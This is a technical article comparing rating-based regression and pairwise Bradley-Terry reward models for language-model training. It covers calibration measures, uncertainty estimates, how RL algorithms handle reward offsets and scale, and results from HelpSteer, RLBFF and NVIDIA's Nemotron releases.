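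A reward model that predicts ratings correctly may still not predict how often readers prefer one response to another. Two responses with correctly predicted ratings of 3 and 2 might split readers 60 to 40 or 95 to 5. A model can also predict these splits exactly and get the ratings wrong, because its predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores.

### What each loss aims at

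A reward model trained by regression on absolute ratings gets the lowest squared error by predicting the average rating. With unlimited data and perfect training, its scores would therefore be calibrated, meaning that responses it scores 3, for example, would have an average human rating of 3. Individual scores could still be wrong. If the model can't distinguish some responses that people rate 4 from an equal number that they rate 2, it scores them all 3. As a result, a calibrated model uses the ends of the scale less often than annotators do.

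Bradley-Terry training aims at calibrated probabilities, because its loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals the share of people who choose the response.

Neither loss guarantees that scores will match human judgments on new data. A network partly memorizes its training examples, and with one vote per pair the Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing predicted probabilities toward 0 or 1. New annotators may also judge differently. If they are half a point stricter than those who rated the training data, every predicted rating will be half a point too high, even if the model ranks the responses perfectly.

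A well-calibrated model can still be useless. Wang and colleagues report an average coherence rating of 3.64 out of 4 in HelpSteer2. A model that gave every response a 3.64 would be perfectly calibrated for coherence on that dataset, but it couldn't distinguish a clear answer from a muddled one. A pairwise model that always predicted 50% would also be perfectly calibrated without identifying the better response in any pair.

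### Expected calibration error

The usual measure for probabilities is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins of similar probability, compares the average prediction in each bin with what happened, and averages the differences:

error = sum over bins of (bin's share of all predictions) × | observed share − average predicted probability |

Here is an invented example with 100 pairs and two bins, where A is always the response that the model scores higher:

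| Predicted chance of preferring A | Pairs | Average prediction | People preferred A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 60 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% to 100% | 40 | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the predictions are off by eight percentage points on average. This model is overconfident in both bins.

Test sets usually list the better response first. If calibration were measured only in that order, the first response would win every time, and even a calibrated 70% prediction that it wins would look 30 points too low. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting every pair twice, once in each order.

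The same procedure works for levels, with average ratings in place of observed shares. If the responses in a bin have an average score of 3.1 and an average rating of 2.8, the difference for that bin is 0.3 rating points.

Errors can cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two weather forecasts that both give rain a 30% chance but differ in the chances of sun and snow. If it rains on 20% of the days with one forecast and 40% of the days with the other, the average is 30% and the measured error is zero, although both forecasts were wrong about rain. A reward model could also be overconfident about medical questions and underconfident about limericks, yet have a low overall error.

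### Why staying in range is not enough

Wang and colleagues call the scores of their regression models "well-calibrated" because they typically stay between 0 and 4, the range of the training ratings, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. Their best pairwise model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.50 to 2.65.

That pairwise model started as a regression model. Pairwise training and extrapolating its weights stretched its score range to about nine times the width of the rating scale, and almost all of the new range lies below zero. The Bradley-Terry loss did not prevent this downward shift, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

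Predictions that stay within the range of the human ratings aren't evidence of calibration. A model that gave 3.5 to responses people rate 1, and 0.5 to responses people rate 4, would also stay in range. Squared error makes the range easy to learn, since predicting 8 for a response rated 4 gives a loss of 16. To test calibration, a researcher would have to group held-out responses by predicted rating and compare each group's average prediction with its average human rating. Wang and colleagues report no such test, and RewardBench can't be used for one because it records only which response is better.

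Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared reward models' average scores for HelpSteer prompts with the average human ratings. They measured correlation, which stays the same if every score is halved or raised by two points, so a high correlation doesn't show that the scores equal the ratings.

Wang and colleagues also found that a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. They conclude that a pairwise model's score can't show by itself whether a response is good. The conclusion is sound, because nothing in pairwise training connects a score to a particular level of quality, but this observation is weak support for it. RewardBench's harder chat category pairs good responses with great ones, so a good response can easily be the worse one in its pair. Even a model that predicted every rating perfectly could have some score, perhaps 2.5, at which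 responses were the better one in their pair half the time.

### Turning ratings into probabilities and back

A regression model needs an assumption about noise before it can give a probability. Suppose it predicts a rating of 3.2 for response A and 2.6 for response B. Suppose also that the difference a person perceives varies around 0.6, following a logistic distribution with scale s. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives the chance that the perceived difference is above zero, so that the person prefers A:

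P(A preferred to B) = σ( (3.2 − 2.6) / s )

| Noise scale s | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 92% |

The Bradley-Terry formula sets the scale factor s to 1, but one step on a rating scale need not equal one unit in that formula. A developer can choose s by testing which value best predicts some held-out choices, so a regression model needs at least a little pairwise data to give trustworthy probabilities.

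The model's errors on held-out ratings can't fully replace data on people's direct choices between responses. Suppose the model scores response A 0.6 points higher than response B, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the errors for A and B are unrelated, A has a 70% chance of getting the higher rating. If they have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same generous annotator rated both responses, they partly cancel, and the chance rises to 77%. A person's direct choice may also differ from the one the ratings imply.

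In the other direction, a pairwise model needs anchors, which are responses with both a score and a human rating. Suppose people rate a response with a score of −20 a 1, and a response with a score of −4 a 3. The straight line through these two points is:

rating = 3.5 + score / 8

A new response with a score of −12 would then get a predicted rating of 2. More anchors would show whether a straight line fits and average out noise in the ratings. But anchors for one prompt are useful for another only if both prompts have the same offset. If the model scores every answer to the second prompt 8 points too high, the converted ratings will be one point too high.

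### Predicting more than an average

A single predicted rating can't show whether annotators agreed. Two reward models from 2024 therefore predicted a distribution of scores.

Nicolai Dorka's reward model, QRM, used quantile regression, which estimates the value that a given share of ratings falls below (a quantile). To estimate the 90% quantile, the loss penalizes a prediction below the rating nine times as heavily as one the same distance above it. A response's low and high quantiles will be far apart if annotators' ratings range widely, but will all be 2 if everyone gives it a 2.

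Lou and colleagues' uncertainty-aware reward model, URM, predicted a mean and a variance. *RewardUQ* describes models of this kind as treating each response's reward as a random draw from a bell curve. This randomness moves the predicted preference towards 50%. If two fixed scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring response has an 88% chance of being preferred. If the rewards instead have means 2 apart and a variance of 2 each, that chance falls to about 78%. A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent a split between annotators who rate a response 0 and those who rate it 4.

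### Learning rating probabilities from pairs

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) starts from an ordinary chat model, which reads a prompt, a response and an instruction to score the response from 1 to 9. The method takes the probability the model gives each of these digits as its next word and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which produces a distribution of ratings. The reward is the average of that distribution.

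For a pair of responses, the model calculates the chance that A has the higher rating:

P(A above B) = sum over steps k of P(A's rating is k) × P(B's rating is below k)

Suppose A has a 20% chance of a 5, a 50% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7, and B has a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 6. The result is:

0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60

The formula gives A a 60% chance of being rated higher than B, B an 8% chance of being rated higher than A, and a tie a 32% chance. Because it counts a tie as a win for neither, two responses with identical distributions would each get less than 50%. Estimating the chance that a person prefers A therefore requires deciding how to divide the ties. Ignoring them would raise A's chance from 60% to 88%.

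Training on pairwise choices increases P(A above B) whenever annotators chose A over B. The scores stay between 1 and 9, but this training doesn't ensure that they are at the right level. Moving a small amount of A's probability from rating k to rating k + 1 raises P(A above B) by that amount times the probability that B's rating is k. This change is never negative, so training pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1. The chosen answer is pushed towards 9 even if both answers are bad.

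Quality labels counteract this by tying "bad" to steps 1 to 3, "normal" to 4 to 6 and "good" to 7 to 9. In the simplest version, training maximizes the chance that both ratings fall within their labelled ranges and that the winner's rating is higher. When a good response beat a bad one, this version treats a 7 and a 9 for the winner the same, so it stops pushing the two responses' ratings apart once they are in their ranges. The final version allows more combinations of ratings, which restores some pressure towards the extremes.

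For general prompts, the quality labels came mostly from the language model GPT-4o, which scored responses on criteria such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The team converted each average score into one of the three labels. For mathematics and code, the team compared responses with known answers and relabelled wrong ones as bad. It also dropped pairs in which the losing response had the better label.

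The range boundaries are partly arbitrary. In one test, the team used a scale from 0 to 9 and defined "good" as 6 to 9 and "normal" as 4 and 5. The average over four benchmarks changed only from 73.9% to 73.8%. The two versions order responses about equally well, even though a score of 6 means "normal" in one and "good" in the other.

### Do the quality labels improve calibration?

The team measured expected calibration error on RewardBench with models of 32 billion parameters. It added up the probabilities within each of the three quality ranges and compared them with the true quality labels, which GPT-4o and people had verified. The last column shows the usual test of which response in a pair scores higher:

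| Model | Calibration error | Accuracy reported with it | Accuracy on RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, the base model | 26.7% | 69.6% | not given |
| Trained on pairs | 10.6% | 81.0% | 91.3% |
| Trained on pairs and quality labels | 5.2% | 90.9% | 88.9% |

The two accuracy columns evidently measure different things. The first is probably the share of responses that the model placed in the right quality range. If so, the quality labels made the model much better at this but slightly worse at ordering responses, and a test based only on order would have shown only the decline.

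The drop from 26.7% to 10.6% occurred even though the formula for pairwise training doesn't require correct levels. The chat model had already learned roughly what a 3 or an 8 means, and training on many different pairs may have improved this through generalization.

However, GPT-4o supplied most of the training labels and helped verify the test labels, so part of the further drop to 5.2% may have come from the model learning GPT-4o's standards. The calibration test also didn't include a regression model or a Bradley-Terry model with rated anchors, so it can't show whether predicting a distribution gives better levels than these simpler methods.

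In a second test, which used human judgment more directly, experts selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly poor responses, each with its prompt. The model trained on pairs alone generally scored the good responses above 5 and the poor ones below 5. With quality labels added to the training, the good responses scored between 7 and 9 and the poor ones between 1 and 3. This shows that the model can separate clearly good responses from clearly poor ones, but a model that gave every response either a 1 or a 9 could do just as well. Testing the middle of the scale would require ordinary responses too.

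### Measured calibration of pairwise probabilities

*RewardUQ* measured calibration in reward models that learn from pairwise choices and estimate how uncertain each score is because of limited training data. More data would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't remove disagreement among annotators.

Each model gives a response a score and a margin on either side. Suppose response A scores 1.0 with a margin of 0.3, and response B scores 0.4 with a margin of 0.2. With a gap of 0.6, A has a 65% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 75% at the largest gap the margins allow, 1.1, and falls to 52% at the smallest, 0.1.

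The study compared four ways to find the margins:

- training several small scoring networks on top of one language model and measuring how far their scores differ
- doing the same with several sets of small adjustments to the whole language model
- switching off random parts of the last hidden state and measuring how much the implied reward changes
- calculating from the training data how precisely it determines the weights of a single linear layer

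In the first two methods, differences between prompt offsets would look like uncertainty, so the team added a penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues that pulls scores towards zero.

The team trained the models on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. All four methods had expected calibration errors below 0.1 for the models built on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, which means the predicted probabilities were off by less than ten percentage points on average. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and its more confident ones were slightly too confident.

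These results are probably better than those of a typical pairwise reward model, because the team considered only training settings that gave a calibration error of at most 0.05 on UltraFeedback's validation pairs. A developer who chose settings for accuracy alone might get much worse probabilities. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment, for example, when a plain Bradley-Terry model scored the wrong response higher, the average gap between the two scores implied near certainty.

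The upper and lower limits on the probabilities had errors below 0.01, but this result is weaker than it looks because the measure penalizes an upper limit only when it is below the observed share, and a lower limit only when it is above that share. Limits of 0% and 100% would always have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks models by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. No method was best in every setting. The score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

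Each pair in RewardBench has one correct answer, so a calibrated 70% means that the model is right in 70% of such cases, not that 70% of people would prefer that response. Testing whether a model predicts the share of people who prefer a response requires many people's votes on each pair. Thies and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Halpern and colleagues that aims to match the share of annotators who prefer each response by combining the predictions of several reward models.

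### Calibration when choosing among four responses

Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They tested the Bradley-Terry models listed on the benchmark's leaderboard and left out the category in which several answers can be correct. They also excluded two QRM models, whose outputs don't have the meaning the calculation requires.

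The calculation extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four scores:

P(response i is best) = e^rᵢ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The paper's formula omits the exponentials. Its r presumably stands for scores that are already exponentiated, because raw scores could give negative probabilities.

Models with better calibration also tended to have higher accuracy. We would expect this if most models are highly confident. A model that always gives its first choice a 99% chance is four points overconfident if it is right 95% of the time, and 29 points overconfident if it is right 70% of the time. Calibration was most closely related to accuracy in safety and in detecting off-topic answers, and least in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two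 categories, while one small mistake can make a mathematical answer wrong.

Errors from this test aren't comparable with those in *RewardUQ* because the error depends on the number of responses being compared. Suppose a model gives its first choice a 99% chance but is right only 75% of the time. With two responses, both predictions are off by 24 points, so the error is 0.24. With four, the first prediction is off by 24 points and the other three by an average of 8, so the error is only 0.12, even though the model is just as overconfident about its first choice.

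Calibration for the best response doesn't guarantee calibration for pairs, either. In one of Thies and colleagues' examples, all six possible orders of three items are equally likely, but a model gives a one-third chance to each of the orders 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2 and no chance to the others. Each item correctly has a one-third chance of coming first. But item 1 comes ahead of item 2 in two of the three orders, so the model gives it a two-thirds chance of beating item 2 when the true chance is one half. A Bradley-Terry model couldn't make this mistake, because its formula uses the same scores to calculate both kinds of probability. Its pairwise probabilities can still be wrong if people's choices don't follow that formula.

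## Does the choice matter once the reward model is used?

Whether a reward model is trained on ratings or pairwise choices matters most when a developer needs to know if a response is good in itself. The model can learn this from ratings, but not from choices between responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this information, because it depends only on the differences in reward between responses to one prompt. The size of those differences affects training, but no published experiment shows whether ratings or pairwise choices produce more useful differences.

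### Keeping only good training examples

Developers usually train a language model to imitate good answers before they start reinforcement learning, and scores can help them select those answers. The experiments in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers applied thresholds to the average of the four ratings. With a regression model, developers can use the same method on unrated responses.

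In the earlier example of good tax answers and bad chess answers, suppose a developer keeps every response that scores at least 3. With Model 1, which matches the ratings, the developer keeps both tax answers. Model 3 has the same Bradley-Terry loss, but with it the developer keeps both chess answers and discards the tax answers.

A pairwise model can still select the highest-scoring of, say, ten responses to each prompt. This keeps one response even if all ten are bad, so in the example it would keep a chess answer that people rated 1. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering because these models allow both methods.

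Model 3 is a worst case, because the offsets of real pairwise models partly correlate with quality. But a regression model's predictions can also be too high or too low on new data, so a developer should check the threshold against some human ratings of the kind of response it will be used to filter.

### Why reinforcement learning needs no level

For one prompt x, reinforcement learning maximizes the average of the total reward over the language model's own responses:

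average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

The best possible language model has these probabilities:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) e^( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, solve the formula for the score:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Putting this into the average gives:

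β log Z(x) − β × average of log( π(y | x) / π*(y | x) )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The average in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The total is therefore highest at π = π*.

Adding a prompt offset c(x) to every score multiplies the top of the fraction by e^( c(x)/β ) and multiplies Z(x) by the same number, so the offset cancels. Multiplying the scores by a constant does change the result. Here are two responses that were equally likely before training, with β = 0.5:

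| | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| Add 100 | 102 | 101 | 88% |
| Double | 4 | 2 | 98% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation. It puts the formula for r(x, y) into the Bradley-Terry loss. The term β log Z(x), which would be very hard to calculate, is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

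### Offsets and scale in real training

A real training run moves toward the best solution in many steps. Each step samples some responses and makes those with high scores more likely. If all the scores for a prompt are around 100, even the worst sampled responses count as high-scoring, which makes the updates noisy. Training algorithms therefore compare each score with a baseline.

Wang and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, with four sampled responses per prompt. The baseline for each response was the average score of the other three. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a more recent algorithm, normally subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows what each method makes of the same four scores:

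| Scores | Average of the others subtracted | Standardized within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2.67, 0, −1.33, −1.33 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 13, 11, 10, 10 | 2.67, 0, −1.33, −1.33 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 6, 2, 0, 0 | 5.33, 0, −2.67, −2.67 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |

Both methods remove the offset, but only standardizing removes the scale. PPO removes neither exactly. It uses a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, so the critic has to learn each prompt's offset. If its prediction is five points too low, every response looks five points better than it should until the prediction improves.

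The runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by its standard deviation, and they have no KL penalty. Their optimizer, AdamW, largely adjusts for the overall size of the updates, so doubling every reward would probably change little. But a prompt whose rewards are far apart still has more influence than one whose rewards are close together. The tool-use rewards in these runs measure the share of required criteria a response meets, so their scale has a clear meaning. With a Bradley-Terry model, though, a prompt could gain influence merely because people agree about which of its responses are better.

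### Which prompts matter most?

Training changes a language model's answers to many prompts at once, and improving one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that pairwise choices can't show which of these tradeoffs are worth making. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B makes small improvements on two others. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, model A is much better overall.

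No training method that uses only choices within prompts can find the best model for every possible set of models and preferences. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 the better limerick. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about medicine and the other about limericks. Their data are identical, so any such method has to choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

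The theorem covers labels that record only the winner, not strength labels or comparisons between answers to different prompts. It also doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and there is no problem if one model can make all the improvements. Whitfill and Slocum looked for conflicts between prompts by following 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Such conflicts could explain this, but so could overfitting.

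Another of their theorems states exactly what the reward has to get right. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ always rank language models in the same order if, and only if:

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

The offset b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, but the positive number a must be the same for every prompt. A reward model therefore doesn't have to measure how good the answers to each prompt are, but it must measure the differences in quality between them in the same unit across prompts.

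A Bradley-Terry model bases the size of a reward gap on how often people agree. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, correcting an obvious spelling mistake can therefore produce as large a gap as correcting dangerous health advice. Ratings from 0 to 4 should do better, since raters might take off one point for a spelling mistake and four for dangerous advice. These ratings still couldn't express a ratio as large as 100 to 0.2.

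Whitfill and Slocum are right to reject Likert ratings as a substitute, but not for the reason they give. They argue that a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. But their own theorem lets the zero point of the scale move freely for each prompt, so ratios between ratings don't matter. Every step on the scale does have to be worth the same, and Likert ratings don't guarantee that.

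Labels with a perfect common unit wouldn't help if the training algorithm removed that unit. Suppose four medical answers score 4, 4, 4 and 0, and four answers that differ only in style score 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.0. Standardizing each group turns both sets of scores into 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the dangerous answer and the slightly clumsy one are penalized equally. Standard GRPO does this, so it discards the size of the difference between scores whether the reward model learned from ratings or from choices.

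### Asking how much a better answer is worth

To get a common unit, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and Chatbot Arena. The labellers had a fixed budget across all prompts, but no money changed hands. They reported that stating an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better response.

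Replacing the text "#NAME?" with a real answer about data structures got a value of 6.34. Replacing an accurate explanation of the nuclear family with a more formal one got 0.13.

If w is the amount for moving from response A to response B, the loss is:

loss = ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) − w )²

These labels are pairwise comparisons that also record how much better one response is than the other. Training on them resembles regression on ratings, but the target is a difference, so the prompt offset still cancels. The resulting reward model would have a unit but no fixed zero point, so a developer couldn't use it to filter responses by a threshold.

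Whitfill and Slocum used this loss in a version of DPO, so they trained language models directly. They compared the reward differences implied by each model with the stated amounts on held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on amounts than for the one trained on choices. They take this as a sign that the amounts contain real information about strength of preference that Bradley-Terry training misses.

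The test favors the model that learned from amounts, because that model trained on the same kind of label and the same squared error that the test uses. Ordinary DPO isn't trained to put its rewards on the same scale as those labels. If the amounts for two pairs are 0.5 and 1, and a model predicts 2 and 4, its squared errors are 2.25 and 9, even though dividing its predictions by four would make both correct. Rescaling the ordinary DPO model's predictions first would have made the test fairer.

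They also report that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise when people judge one pair, not for how true differences in quality vary from pair to pair.

Three training experiments provide better evidence. In the first, the labellers compared the answers of two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favored the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and training on amounts did much better in those. The same people gave both the amounts and the overall preferences, so part of the advantage may come from their trying to be consistent.

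The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of people. One language model learned from the exact differences between the reward model's scores, and the other only from which response scored higher. The first reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after more than 14,000. This shows how much the size of the difference in scores could help if labellers reported it without error.

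For the third, they trained on the human labels:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the response people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
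| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the amounts helped with important differences and hurt with stylistic ones. But both models scored close to chance on the first test. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a gain of 2.1 points is about ten more wins and could be noise.

### Training with HelpSteer2's labels

Wang and colleagues also trained language models to test how useful their preference data was. All the runs started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and language models judged the results on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers to 805 fairly simple requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for answer length. Arena Hard compares answers to 500 difficult requests with those of an older GPT-4. In MT Bench, GPT-4 Turbo scores answers from 1 to 10.

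| Training | MT Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on the annotators' preferences | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO on pairs made from ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| PPO with the best combined reward model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| PPO with an older regression model | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 |

The two DPO runs used the same training setup and the same search over settings. The model trained on annotators' preferences scored higher than the one trained on pairs made from ratings, by 7.8 points on AlpacaEval and 5.1 on Arena Hard. These gaps are too large for the choice of test prompts to explain easily. Training on the pairs made from ratings lowered the language model's scores on both tests from where they were before DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that, for pairwise training, it is better to collect choices than to adapt ratings.

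However, the two sets probably differ more in which pairs they contain than in which response wins each pair. The two kinds of label rarely give opposite winners, but conversion drops the pairs with equal ratings. The converted set should also contain roughly 1,600 pairs that NVIDIA had removed from the preferences because annotators disagreed or had no overall preference. The result may therefore be largely due to NVIDIA's filtering. The result also doesn't test regression, since DPO used the ratings only to pick winners.

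The PPO runs are even harder to interpret. The combined reward model had a newer base model than the regression model and scored about five points higher on RewardBench. The run with the combined model also had two rounds of PPO, while the run with the regression model had one because a second round didn't help.

Other choices mattered more than the labels. With the same combined reward model, switching from PPO to REINFORCE added 26 points on Arena Hard, bringing the score to 85.0. REINFORCE scored 57.6 on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues suggest that REINFORCE's simple baseline was more reliable than PPO's critic, but REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses per step. Using the strength of preferences hardly affected DPO, whose plain, margin and scaled versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard.

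A direct test would be to train the same language model twice with the same algorithm, once with NVIDIA's best regression model and once with its best Bradley-Terry model. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with SMORM don't answer the question, because their joint model was also trained on extra responses.

### HelpSteer3 and the limits of reward-model tests

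For its next large dataset, NVIDIA collected preferences on the same scale as before. *HelpSteer3-Preference* contains 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. NVIDIA still collected absolute judgments in a related dataset of written feedback, which supplied the prompts and responses. Annotators for that dataset began their feedback by stating how helpful each response was.

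The team trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three reward models, using REINFORCE with the same kind of baseline as before. The first two learned only from pairwise choices, and the third was the older combined model:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English data | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual data | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
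| HelpSteer2, ratings and then choices | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The language model scored 62.4 on Arena Hard before training. Training with the reward model that scored best on RM-Bench improved it the least, while training with the one that scored worst improved it a lot. The reward model that produced the largest improvement did score best on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognize correct answers. Each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data, which may explain some of the differences. Even so, a lead of a point or two on a benchmark like these is poor evidence that one label format will lead to a better language model.

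### Yes-or-no judgments

Later in 2025, NVIDIA researchers returned to judging responses separately, but without a five-step scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, ask whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy of information. They give reasons for each part of this design:

- People give different meanings to a 3 and a 4, and these differences are harder to control for narrow qualities such as conciseness.
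- People who write feedback online usually discuss one thing at a time, and judgments of pairs can depend on which response comes first.
- A stated principle makes clear why a response was good or bad.

They used a language model to extract about 1.2 million judgments from HelpSteer3's written feedback. They kept only principles that all of a response's annotators had mentioned in similar terms, which left about 33,000 distinct judgments. Their reward model learns to answer yes or no, and its score is log P(yes) − log P(no). They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model built from the same base model and trained on preferences for the same prompts and responses:

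| Training labels and test method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes or no on helpfulness only | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Many principles, tested on accuracy only | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Many principles, with one chosen for each test category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The second row comes closest to comparing the two formats. It uses a very short absolute scale, where "yes" means that all three annotators found the response mostly or perfectly helpful. It scored higher than pairwise choices by 1.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.5 on JudgeBench, which has only a few hundred pairs. Training the Bradley-Terry model on HelpSteer3's English data alone raised its scores by similar amounts, to 79.9% and 73.7%.

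Most of the larger lead over pairwise choices on JudgeBench depends on choosing a principle for each test category. The principle for logical reasoning was "ethical compliance", which doesn't describe the task. When accuracy is the principle for every category, the lead falls from 7.4 points to 2.0.

The team then trained the language model Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Its score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with a yes-or-no reward model and to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format either, because the yes-or-no model in this run wrote out its reasoning before each judgment and needed about a hundred times as much computation.

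A rough comparison across papers avoids that difference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* and *RLBFF* both report training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a fast reward model built from the same network. With a reward model trained on pairwise choices, the language model scored 9.24 on MT Bench and 60.0 on WildBench, a test based on real user requests. With one trained on yes-or-no judgments, it scored 9.17 and 59.2. The training algorithms and data also differed, so these results only suggest that the choice matters little.

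### Reward models in the Nemotron releases

NVIDIA's recent language models don't clearly favor either format. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on human choices for one pass through the data, because longer training gave worse results. In the same month, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) introduced a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives scores. The stated reason, that such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder to exploit, supports written reasoning rather than a particular kind of label.

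The model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* in fact learns from both kinds. It reads two responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then gives a ranking from 1, if the first response is far better, to 6, if the second is. During its own training, its reward is:

reward = −10 (if the format is wrong) − error in score 1 − error in score 2 − error in ranking

If the correct answers are 4, 3 and 3, and the model gives 5, 3 and 2, it loses one point for the first score and one for the ranking.

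NVIDIA sampled 16 responses to each prompt to train the language model. To avoid comparing every pair, it arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next. Each response's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores, before adjustments for length. The ranking matters only if two scores are equal. If both responses get a 4 and the ranking is 2, the first score rises to 5.5 and the second falls to 2.5. The tie becomes a three-point gap, while scores of 4 and 3 would stay one point apart.

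This method also gives the shortest response a bonus if its quality reaches the 80th percentile among responses to the same prompt, so the method doesn't need a fixed quality cutoff.

Later releases kept the generative approach with some changes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of model as *Nemotron 3 Nano*, but compares all pairs of responses to get a better training signal. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds written principles, which let NVIDIA guide the language model's behavior on topics such as safety and its own identity. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), whose model also handles images and video, combines the formats without a reward model. It adds DPO's pairwise loss to a second loss for learning whether each response was correct.

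In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* replaced the circle with a fixed opponent. The reward model now compares every response with an answer from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B, and the reward is the average of scores on several criteria. All the responses to a prompt now face the same comparison, whereas in a circle a response could score higher because its neighbors happened to be weak.
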